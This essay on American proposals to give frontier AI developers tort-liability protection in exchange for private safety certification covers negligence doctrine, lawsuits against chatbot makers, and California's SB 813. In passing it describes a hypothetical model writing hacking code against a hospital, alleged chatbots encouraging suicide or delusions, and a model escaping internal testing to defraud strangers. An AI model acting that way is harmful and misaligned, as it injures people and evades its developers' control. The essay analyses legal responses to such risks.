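# Voluntary certification of frontier AI developers in exchange for protection from tort lawsuits

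## How tort law reaches AI developers, and what a liability shield changes

Since 2025, several American proposals and state bills have offered AI companies a voluntary trade. A *frontier developer*, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, would submit to safety audits by a private *certifier* in exchange for some protection from lawsuits over injuries to which an AI model contributed. A public body would license and oversee the certifier, and revoke its license if it did the job badly. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, set out one version. California's SB 813 began as another, but legislators weakened its protection from lawsuits, and the legislative analysis of January 2026 no longer lists any. The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

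The value of protection from tort lawsuits depends on what a developer would face in court without it. Torts are civil wrongs for which the injured person can sue for damages. American judges have made most tort law case by case, and each of the fifty states has its own version (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). Legislators can change tort law by statute, and they would do so by creating a *liability shield*, meaning any legal protection, strong or weak, that certification brings.

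### Negligence

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

In a negligence case, the judge first decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. People and companies owe a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure the bodies or property of anyone they foreseeably put at risk. This duty doesn't require a contract, but it is much narrower when the harm is purely financial or emotional. If the judge rules that the defendant owed no duty, the case ends before a jury considers what the defendant did.

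Breach means that the defendant fell below the *standard of care*, the level of precaution that courts expect of a reasonable person or firm. Juries usually decide this, drawing on expert testimony and industry custom. A developer is more likely to be found in breach if it ignored safety practices that its competitors follow. Following every applicable rule helps its defense but doesn't rule out liability, because courts typically treat compliance with regulation as "necessary, but not sufficient" for avoiding liability, as van der Merwe and colleagues put it.

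Causation can be hard to prove because the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Suppose a developer skipped a round of safety tests and its model later gave someone dangerous advice. The plaintiff would have to show both that the advice caused the injury and that the tests would have prevented it, perhaps because the developer would have found the flaw and delayed the release. Judges also reject liability for injuries that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

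Damage is a kind of loss that tort law compensates, such as a broken leg or a burned building. Lost profits on their own usually don't qualify.

### A hospital sues

In a hypothetical case, a criminal with modest technical skill pays for access to a developer's model and uses it to break into a hospital's network. The model finds the weak point and writes the code for the attack. The hospital loses $40 million, partly in ruined equipment and erased records and partly in cancelled treatment. The criminal has too little money to be worth suing, so the hospital sues the developer for negligence. Such an attack is plausible. Ramakrishnan cites a February 2026 Bloomberg report about a hacker who used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data.

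The hospital's first difficulty is that someone other than the developer deliberately attacked it. This is *third-party misuse*, in which someone uses the developer's model to harm others, and it is the hardest kind of case to predict. The developer will argue that the criminal was an *intervening cause*, a later wrongdoer whose act breaks the link between the developer's conduct and the loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that, under the modern approach, misuse breaks that link only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. The hospital has good evidence that the attack was foreseeable, much of it from the industry. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic held back a model from general release because of what it could do for hackers. A developer that has published an assessment of its model's hacking ability will struggle to argue that a hacking attack was unforeseeable.

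But judges sometimes rule that a seller owes no duty even when some buyers will foreseeably do harm. Car dealers, for instance, do not have to check that their customers have valid driving licenses. Some courts have protected gun makers from suits over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such suits were socially undesirable or too hard to administer. States have differed on this, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect they could split over AI too.

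Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and robs a crypto wallet. It seems wrong to hold the developer liable simply because its model teaches well. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse. The hospital's case lies somewhere between these two extremes, and much depends on how specific the model's help was and what the developer did to prevent it.

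That last point, called breach, requires the hospital to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and this one did not. The hospital might argue that the developer should have tested the model's hacking ability before release, trained it to refuse such requests, or watched for suspicious accounts. The fact that the criminal got past the safeguards is, by itself, weak evidence of breach. The UK's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so even a careful developer's safeguards will sometimes fail.

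The hospital must then show that the missing precaution led to the break-in. First, it must show that the criminal used this model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it may have logs. If the criminal downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and ran it privately, there may be no record. The hospital must also show that the criminal would have failed without the model, which is harder when a rival company has an equally capable one. Finally, it must show that the safeguard it says was missing would have stopped him.

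Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks this last step is so difficult with opaque AI systems that developers should be liable without proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if carelessness raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it. This would help the hospital a great deal but, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges, it is an unusually generous version of the rule to plaintiffs. The hospital could not count on its judge applying it.

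The developer could dispute even the $40 million. Under the *economic-loss rule*, courts generally refuse negligence damages for financial loss that comes without physical injury or property damage. The rule would not block damages for the ruined equipment. It might also allow damages for income lost from cancelled treatment, to the extent that the loss followed from the ruined equipment. The two sides could dispute at length whether erased records are property. The developer will also argue that the hospital neglected its own security, which in most states would reduce the award.

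### Product liability and strict liability

Product liability law covers injuries caused by defective products. A plaintiff can argue that the product departed from its intended design, that the design itself was unsafe, or that the seller failed to warn of a danger. Lawyers often call these claims strict, though some closely resemble negligence, because a common test for a design defect weighs a product's risks against its usefulness. Plaintiffs benefit from being able to focus on the model rather than on what the developer's staff knew and did. But the doctrine covers only products that someone sells or distributes, so it would not reach a developer whose model was stolen or did damage while employees were still using it internally.

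It also applies only to products, and courts disagree on whether software is one. They have traditionally hesitated to treat it as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In 2023, a California trial court ruled that social media platforms are not products, but let the negligence claims against them proceed. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app is a product.

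Strict liability in its fuller sense makes a defendant pay for harm regardless of how careful it was. Courts reserve it for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. Ramakrishnan is more doubtful. Courts have generally imposed this liability on people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them. The most recent *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, also excludes any activity in common usage, and more companies are likely to build models with dangerous abilities. Unless a legislature imposes strict liability by statute, the hospital is unlikely to win on this claim.

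### How far the courts have got

Plaintiffs tend to plead several of these theories at once. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson PC, lists negligence, defective design, failure to warn and *negligent entrustment*. Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person the defendant should have known was likely to misuse it. That theory would fit the hospital's case if the developer had ignored warning signs on the criminal's account.

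The most cited ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother's suit over her teenage son's suicide after he used a chatbot. In May 2025 the federal trial judge refused to dismiss the main claims. Lawyers disagree about whether the judge held that the chatbot is a product. Ramakrishnan reads the order as holding that such chatbots are products. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) reads it more narrowly, as treating the app as a product only where the defect arises from its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, from early 2026, describes the question as still open. The narrower reading is probably safer to rely on, and a trial judge's order does not bind other courts. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no higher court will review the order.

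Most tort claims settle, and settlements set no precedent. Mondaq found that courts had adopted no general theory of a developer's duty or of what makes a chatbot defective. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, another suit over a teenager's suicide, the court had not yet resolved duty, defect or causation. In its answer, OpenAI alleges that the teenager already had a mental illness, which is an argument about causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will decide many of the negligence claims.

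Lawsuits against AI developers are accumulating much faster than courts are resolving the questions they raise. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In one week that October, Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints against the company. Eight came from state attorneys general, whose main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. A shield that covered only private injury claims would not block those eight suits.

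Most of the private plaintiffs are users or their families. For the hospital, the most relevant suits are those in which a user hurt somebody else. One concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let the son's estate proceed with its suit despite a parallel case in state court, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported. The ruling was procedural and did not decide liability.

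The mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 comes closer still, because the victims had no connection to the gunman's chats. A survivor sued OpenAI in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss another suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The hospital would face the same foreseeability and duty arguments. A widow has told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If a court decided that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, developers would be shielded from some claims without being certified.

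Some legislators want to make it easier to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would settle by statute whether AI systems are products. It would let plaintiffs sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A House Democrat has since proposed a draft bill with a similar aim, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In California, a 2025 law already prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

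### Four strengths of protection

A shield can leave the hospital's case almost unchanged or end it at the outset. The table lists the main forms of shield from weakest to strongest.

| Protection for a certified developer | What the hospital must prove | What the developer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | Duty, breach, causation and damage, as in any negligence case | Nothing; it may show the jury its certificate |
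| Rebuttable presumption of due care | The same, with enough evidence of carelessness to overcome the presumption | That it held a valid certificate |
| Affirmative defense | The same as in any negligence case | That it was certified and met the statute's conditions; it then wins even if it was careless |
| Full immunity | That an exception applies; otherwise it loses however strong its evidence | That the immunity covers this claim |

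The weakest form of liability shield adds little to existing law. A developer can already tell a jury that it passed an outside audit, and the jury can decide how much weight to give that.

A presumption of due care may not give the developer much more protection. The court would assume that the developer took due care until the hospital produced enough evidence to the contrary, but the hospital already has the burden of proving carelessness. If ordinary evidence can overcome the presumption, the hospital needs much the same witnesses and documents as it would without one. The presumption gives more protection when a statute raises the level of proof needed to overcome it, for example to *clear and convincing evidence*, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of ordinary civil cases. It would also matter more if courts made carelessness easier to prove. Ramakrishnan wants courts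 to let a jury infer carelessness from a model's plainly flawed behavior alone, such as urging a child toward suicide, and a presumption of due care would weigh against that inference.

An affirmative defense shifts the trial to whether the developer complied with the certifier's rules, and the developer takes on the new burden of proving that it did. Once it has proved this, an email in which its own engineers called the model unsafe no longer helps the hospital, unless the email shows that the developer broke those rules. Immunity goes further because the developer can usually raise it at the outset, before the hospital's lawyers have seen any internal email. Lawmakers often call either arrangement a *safe harbor*, a rule that exempts from liability those who meet stated conditions, so it is not clear from the term alone how much a developer would gain.

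The value of a liability shield depends heavily on the open legal questions, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the developer sees a 50% chance that the judge finds a duty, a 40% chance that the jury then finds carelessness, and a 50% chance that the hospital can then prove causation. If the hospital would recover the full $40 million, the developer's expected loss is 10% of that, or $4 million before legal fees. A presumption that lowers the chance of a carelessness finding to 30% saves the developer $1 million. Immunity, or an affirmative defense that the developer is certain to establish, saves the whole $4 million. If the state's highest court then rules that developers owe a duty to the victims of misuse, the expected loss and both savings double. If it rules that they owe none, even immunity saves the developer only some legal fees in this case, because it would not have to pay damages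 anyway.

If courts ruled that AI models are products, developers would face more claims, so immunity would be worth more to them. But a presumption of due care would not help a certified developer in states where product liability is truly strict, because care is irrelevant to those claims.

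## The case for trading certification for protection from lawsuits

In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor, and Jack Clark, then a policy director at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, first circulated the idea of licensing private companies to regulate AI. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) called for governments to create a market in regulation. Clark and Hadfield expanded the idea in a later paper that Dean Ball names as one of the largest influences on his proposal.

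### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. But if governments leave the job to industry, they argue, companies end up deciding how much risk everyone else should bear. They propose that government decide what results it wants and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every company in the market would have to hire one of these regulators.

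Hadfield used a factory chimney to compare three kinds of regulation in *Private Governance*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Under traditional regulation, the government tells the factory which filter to install. Under performance-based regulation, it sets a maximum level of pollution and lets the factory decide how to stay below it. In a regulatory market, the government still sets the maximum, but independent firms devise the methods for staying below it, and the factory must pick one of those firms.

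Hadfield and Clark use the example of a frontier AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed *red-teaming* company, which attacks models to find out what harm they can be made to do. An expert group would license companies whose testing justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. At first the experts would have to decide what counted as "high confidence" themselves, but they could add numerical measures as the science improved. A company that fell short could lose its license.

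Developers in this market would compare regulators on cost and efficiency, and could switch between them. They should not be able to choose one that accepts less safety, because the government would hold every regulator to the same safety results. This works only if the government checks those results, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the underfunded oversight that preceded the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as cases where such checks failed. They also warn that an industry of two or three companies may be too small to support several competing regulators. This concern applies to frontier AI, where only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

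### What Ball changed

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification, with protection from tort lawsuits as the incentive to join. Hadfield now also defends starting with a voluntary system. She said on The Cognitive Revolution that her original model was mandatory, but that governments can't require companies to hire regulators that mostly don't exist yet. She sees legal protection as a way to start the market for these regulators.

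Ball also gave the certifiers more freedom than Hadfield and Clark did. In Hadfield and Clark's model, the government sets the required outcomes before it licenses anyone, which is how they answer the charge that private regulators lack democratic authority. In Ball's version, the certifiers write the standards. Lawmakers could set numerical targets, such as a maximum number of injuries, once they had data. At the start, certifiers would only have to ensure that developers took more care than usual to prevent physical injury and property loss, so the licensing body would have little to measure the certifiers against.

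Under the plan, a legislature, ideally Congress, would create a commission to license certifiers. Some commissioners would serve because of the office they hold, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The President and Congress would appoint others, preferably from outside government. A state could use its attorney general and the heads of its public research universities instead. The commission would license only bodies with technical and legal credibility and demonstrated independence from the industry. It could investigate them at any time and would audit them periodically before renewing their licenses. But Ball would deny the commission broad power to make rules, to prevent political interference and keep its mission from gradually widening.

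Each certifier would publish technical standards for safety and security. A developer seeking a certificate would choose a certifier, which would audit it once a year. Ball thinks regulation should cover the whole company rather than particular models, because developers update their models almost weekly and today's frontier model soon becomes ordinary. Safeguards might include resistance to *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safety training), monitoring for illicit use, and government testing before release. To keep certifiers independent, a legislature could require their staff to sell any shares in AI companies, bar recent industry employees from their boards, or cap the proportion of staff who came from industry.

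In return, the developer would receive a safe harbor from all tort liability for other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. *Gross negligence* is, roughly, an extreme departure from ordinary care. The hospital in the earlier example could no longer win by proving only ordinary carelessness. The safe harbor might well protect a developer that had skipped one round of tests, but not one that had lied to its certifier about the results. In the earlier made-up numbers, the hospital had a 40% chance of proving carelessness. If it had a 5% chance of proving gross negligence, the developer's expected loss would fall from $4 million to $500,000.

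A certified developer could still face some claims, however careful it had been. It would be liable in tort for harm from its own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from an internal test and began defrauding strangers. The protection would also not cover ordinary corporate accidents, such as a fall at the company's offices, or claims under statutes, including civil rights and consumer protection laws. It is less clear whether the families of users who killed themselves could sue, because Ball's safe harbor covers user misuse, and a teenager who confides in a chatbot is not obviously misusing it.

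Ball first proposed the scheme in an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, with a safe harbor from *all* tort liability in any state that adopted it. That would have covered even the model that escaped from an internal test, unless the developer's conduct was bad enough to trigger the exclusions. One reader objected that developers need an incentive to avoid bad outcomes as well as to follow a good process, since no set of rules will anticipate every risk. The paper's narrower protection partly meets this objection, because a developer would still pay for its own accidents. But a certified developer that met every standard would usually pay nothing when someone misused its model, however much harm resulted.

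### When a certifier loses its license

A developer could lose its protection in two ways. If it stopped meeting the standards, its certifier could withdraw the protection without affecting any other company. If the certifier had been negligent, perhaps by ignoring violations, the commission could revoke the certifier's license. Every developer it had certified would then lose protection, including those that had done nothing wrong.

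Ball designed this collective penalty to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. In his example, Companies A and B both choose Private Regulator C, which is reputed to be lenient. C oversees B poorly, and B's models cause a major harm. The commission revokes C's license, so A loses its protection from tort lawsuits along with B. Because A can foresee this, it has a reason to choose a stricter certifier.

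The essay in Hyperdimensional has a fuller version, with developers called Ganthropic and BlopenAI. Ganthropic is short of computing power and releases a model with a well-known weakness because the fix takes a lot of computing power to run. An attacker exploits the weakness to steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. Investigators then discover that the certifier had informally agreed to exempt Ganthropic from some requirements. Both companies lose their protection. BlopenAI, which is innocent, can find another certifier, but Ganthropic may struggle to find one willing to take the risk.

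This design is clever because it gives each developer a stake in how strictly its certifier treats competitors. But the threat is weaker because BlopenAI can escape it easily. Suppose Company A saves $10 million a year by choosing a lenient certifier, C, and its protection from lawsuits is worth $100 million a year. If there is a 5% chance each year that the commission revokes C's license, and A would then need six months to get a new certificate, A's expected loss is only $2.5 million a year, so it would choose C. The expected loss would match the savings only if the chance of revocation rose to 20%, or if A went two years without protection.

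A legislature could strengthen the threat by making recertification slow, but this would weaken competition between certifiers, which requires that developers can switch easily. Ball doesn't settle whether A would lose protection for injuries that happened while C still had its license. If it did, the threat would be far more serious, but the protection would be worth less to A from the beginning, because someone else's mistake could cancel it retroactively.

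The commission might also be afraid to use this power. Ball calls it a "blunt instrument" and says its bluntness should ensure that the commission revokes licenses only for serious misconduct. But if most frontier developers used the same certifier, revoking its license would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once. Developers would know this too, and might conclude that the most popular certifier was the safest choice, however lax it was. The rule would probably work better if developers were spread across several certifiers, but there may be too few developers for that.

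### Weaker shields

Ball thinks a full safe harbor would be the best incentive, but he also offers weaker versions. One would apply the safe harbor only to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage or some number of deaths. Above that threshold, the developer would get either a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care or no protection.

A threshold would preserve tort law for disasters, but it would treat similar victims very differently. The hospital's $40 million loss is far below the threshold, so the safe harbor would still block its claim. If one attack did $40 million of property damage at each of fifteen hospitals, the total would be $600 million and all fifteen might be able to sue, provided the law counted the attack as a single incident. Someone would have to decide that and estimate the damage before any trial, and Ball suggests that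 the statute name a neutral third party to do it.

Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the nonprofit Fathom to promote ideas like these, also wants to exclude the largest harms from the scheme. He said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that some outcomes would be so catastrophic that nobody should care whether the developer had followed the rules.

Ball's other variant would replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption that covers every kind of tort claim. This protection would be broader but much weaker, and Ball expects some developers would then decline to join. He is probably right, because the presumption would make little difference to the hospital's case.

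### The argument, and why not a government regulator

The argument for the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier models will let some users do serious harm, and developers can prevent part of it.
2. Government agencies are too slow, and too easy to lobby, to write the detailed rules.
3. Lawsuits over misuse are an expensive and erratic way to make developers careful.
4. Competing certifiers would find better methods of oversight, and would apply them before anyone got hurt.
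5. Developers will accept this oversight if it protects them from those lawsuits.

Ball's account of the risks supports the first premise. He expects AI agents that could commit thousands of frauds a day, and thinks it would be unjust to leave the police and taxpayers to deal with each one afterwards. Protection from lawsuits would persuade developers to join only if they fear the courts enough. The other premises need more defense.

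Hadfield's main complaint about government is that it is slow. Statutes and court opinions have grown longer, so legislators and judges take longer to produce them and revisit them less often. Freedman learned a similar lesson from running Colorado's legal cannabis rollout. The state had not foreseen the problems edible products would cause, and its system worked best where regulators could change the rules as they learned. He thinks AI will be much harder to predict than cannabis.

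Ball adds that Congress may not pay for a good regulator even when it wants one. For example, both parties have often supported American export controls on AI chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them, lacks the money to do so properly and relies on outdated computer systems. Ball expects philanthropists to fund private certifiers more generously.

Ball also worries about lobbying, and not only by AI companies. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, among others. A single powerful regulator would give all of them one place to press for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He also argues that developers would share sensitive safety information more readily with a neutral private body than with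 an agency that might use it against them. Antitrust law makes them wary of sharing it directly with each other.

The argument about speed seems right to me about legislation, but it is weaker against a specialist agency. Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes hired capable staff. The argument about money also applies to his own plan, because Congress could underfund the public commission it needs, which must be skilled enough to recognize a negligent certifier.

 

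Hadfield and Clark reply that supervising five or ten private regulators is easier than supervising a thousand companies. That would help in most industries, but there are not a thousand frontier developers. If there were about as many certifiers as developers, supervising the certifiers would be little easier than supervising the developers directly.

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, makes a different objection in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. He fears that governments would lose what expertise they have, because lawmakers would have less reason to follow the technology once private bodies were doing the work. He would accept private governance only if governments built up their own capacity at the same time.

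### Why not the courts?

Ball accepts that tort law should handle most injuries involving AI, but he objects to using it to hold frontier developers liable for what their customers do.

Ball's main complaint is that judges and juries would write the first real safety standards for frontier AI. They have no particular expertise in it, and would have to rule on technical questions on which the world's leading experts disagree. They would also address only the questions that happened to come up in litigation. He thinks one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

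In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and even town governments unable to afford insurance, or unable to get it at all. States responded by capping some damages and requiring better scientific evidence. Ball acknowledges that these reforms made the system more predictable. This concession matters because a legislature worried about erratic verdicts could adopt similar reforms for AI without creating any certifiers.

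Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that injured somebody, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, even if it had done little to cause the injury.

He also argues that any liability regime would amount to strict liability for developers who release their models' weights, because a plaintiff could always claim that keeping the weights private would have been a safer choice. This argument goes too far, because negligence law requires only reasonable precautions, and a jury could decide that the benefits of an open release justified the risk.

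The essay in Hyperdimensional argues that certification could make developers more likely to disclose dangers. Suppose a developer discovers a danger that no outside researcher knows about. It is unlikely to materialize, but would be disastrous if it did, and preventing it would be expensive. Tort law gives the developer a reason to keep quiet, so that it can later argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A certifier could require developers to disclose such dangers, and the safe harbor would make disclosure less risky. Some risk would remain, because the safe harbor doesn't cover recklessness, and a developer that reported a grave danger and then did nothing about it would have created strong evidence of recklessness.

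Ball also points out that tort law is a wasteful way to compensate people. Only about half the money awarded reaches the victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and administrative costs. The federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines delivers about 85%. But that program pays its claimants, and Ball's proposal includes no compensation fund. If the hospital won $40 million in court, it might keep $20 million, whereas under the safe harbor it would get nothing from the developer. The waste also doesn't weaken deterrence, since the developer would pay the full $40 million no matter who received it.

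Freedman answers that preventing injuries matters more than compensating them. He would rather reward companies that can prove they harm fewer people. This is the best reply supporters of the exchange have, but it makes their case depend on certifiers preventing more harm than the fear of lawsuits does.

Leicht points out that supporters of the exchange would have a reason to oppose reforms that fixed the problems they complain about. Developers will trade oversight for protection only if they fear the courts. If legislators or judges made liability predictable and fair to careful companies, fewer developers would need the protection.

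### Telephones, electricity and a magic spring

Ball's most ambitious argument is that AI will become a platform technology, like the railroad or the internet, on which almost all other activity depends. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody would sue it over a customer's misuse of electricity. Ball thinks that making AI developers pay for all misuse would be like making them pay for the harms of civilization itself, so they should have the same protection.

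The comparison is weakest in cases like the hospital attack, where the attacker relied on the model for the technical work. A phone company only carries what a fraudster says. Developers can also take precautions against misuse. Power companies are not expected to know what their customers have plugged in, but Ball himself lists usage monitoring among the safeguards that governance should encourage.

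Ball also mentions that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the American economy. Phone and power companies were shielded from liability for misuse, but they could not opt out of regulation. Their history is therefore a better precedent for combining a liability shield with compulsory regulation than for Ball's scheme, which developers could leave at any time.

The analogy is one of the main arguments for the exchange, but if it persuaded judges to rule that developers owed no duty to the victims of misuse, developers would have little reason to seek a certificate.

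Ball follows the analogy with a thought experiment about a world that has American tort law, but where humans still have the minds of apes. Somebody finds a spring whose water gives anyone who drinks it full human intelligence, fences it off and starts selling the water. Ball says the seller shouldn't be liable for everything that everyone does with human intelligence from then on, at least if we want anyone to stay in the business of selling intelligence.

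Most people would agree, but negligence law would not impose that liability. A court would ask whether the seller had failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented a particular injury. Suppose the seller knew it could cheaply add a mineral that made drinkers unable to plan a massacre, but left it out. Holding the seller liable for the next massacre no longer seems absurd. The seller also has no further involvement once the customer walks away, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own servers supplies the intelligence anew with every request and can stop at any time. The thought experiment fits downloaded weights better, since the developer cannot take those back.

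Ball's point about foreseeability is stronger. A railroad can cause only so many kinds of accident, but people use intelligence for everything they do, so a plaintiff could describe almost any misuse of AI as foreseeable. If foreseeability were the only limit on liability, developers would have very little protection, but a plaintiff must also prove the other elements of negligence. Ball's argument is a good reason for judges to apply those elements firmly when a model has given only general help, but a much weaker reason to excuse a developer whose model carried out the attack.

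### What competition should add

Ball asks why people who dislike monopolies elsewhere accept one in regulation. He expects AI to change how oversight works. Certifiers might use it to generate new safety tests automatically or to monitor developers continuously. Nobody yet knows which methods will work best, so several certifiers could try different ones. Some might specialize in open-weight models, in startups that build agents, or in biology. Certifiers could also work across state lines, so a developer might satisfy several states through one certifier. Freedman described the result as a policy "that can be national, even if it’s not federal," in a news story on the California State Senate's *In The News* page.

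Hadfield argued on The Cognitive Revolution that competition among certifiers might raise standards rather than lower them. Suppose the government requires "state of the art" protection against bioweapons. A certifier that invents a better test then has a reason to show it to the government and point out that its competitors still use the old one. Once the government accepts the new test, everyone has to match it. She thinks the credit rating agencies are a poor comparison, because the law created demand for their ratings, protected them from liability and left nobody to check their work.

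This mechanism is plausible, but it requires a government that sets a demanding outcome and keeps checking whether it is met. Ball's version postpones setting outcomes, so certifiers would at first compete with less pressure to keep their standards high. Freedman adds that the government must examine certifiers' finances, because a certifier that would go bankrupt unless it approved four out of five developers will find a way to approve that many. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, also raises doubts about whether start-ups in this market could survive without AI companies buying them.

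Ball describes a second kind of competition, between certification as a whole and the existing tort system. Some people believe tort law is more effective and less burdensome, and Ball would test this by letting each developer choose between the two. But the choice would show only which system suits developers. The hospital would bear the consequences without having a say, and a developer might prefer certification because it shifted losses onto hospitals.

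### Fathom's role and interests

Fathom has done much of the political work behind the exchange. It sponsored SB 813, and in April 2025 it published an open letter supporting the bill from researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025). Ball was a Fathom fellow when he wrote his paper, though he states that the views in it are his alone. Hadfield is a senior adviser to Fathom.

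Philanthropists fund Fathom, and its *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* says it takes no money from corporations, including frontier AI developers. That rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but Fathom has another because it could become a certifier itself. It told California's legislature that it was one of probably only a handful of organizations with the expertise to qualify. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO," the bill's name for a certifier. Three groups opposing the bill doubted whether any American organization except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements. Fathom's website now lists a vice president for "AI Assurance Provider Services."

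So Fathom was asking legislators to create a market that it hoped to enter. Clark works for a company that could seek certification, as Ball points out in his paper. Legislators therefore have good reason to get independent advice on who should qualify as certifiers and how strictly the state should supervise them. Having a stake in the scheme doesn't make Fathom's or Clark's arguments wrong, and people who understand frontier AI well enough to design such a scheme will often have one.

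Fathom has also moved away from a purely voluntary scheme. In June 2026, Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argued that participation should be mandatory where the risks are catastrophic, such as major cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI. For ordinary harm to people and property, it still favors a voluntary system that attracts companies with market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance. The exchange's main sponsor has therefore returned, for the gravest risks, to something close to Hadfield and Clark's original plan, which required companies to take part.

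## How bills have written the exchange: California, Ohio and other states

Ball's paper offers legislators liability shields of several strengths, and the bills vary even more widely. California's SB 813 started with a stronger shield than Ball's, later offered one that did almost nothing for developers, and became law with no shield. Ohio's HB 628 is much closer to Ball's safe harbor, but it had not left committee by July 2026. Virginia's legislators began with a licensing scheme and enacted a study instead.

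### California's first version

SB 813 was originally about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. In March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the entire text with a scheme for certifying AI models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects every version.

Under the March text, the attorney general would designate private certifiers, called *multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (MROs), for three years at a time. Each applicant would have to submit a plan for checking that developers took "heightened care" to prevent injury and property damage. The plan would have to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and models that act on their own or escape. The attorney general could accept or reject a plan but not change it.

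Certification would have given defendants an affirmative defense against any claim for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. A defendant would only have had to show that the model was certified when the injury happened.

The March text protected developers far more than Ball's safe harbor would. It had neither his exclusion of recklessness and gross negligence nor his restriction to other people's misuse.

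It also protected everyone else who might be sued over a certified model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from either the company or the developer.

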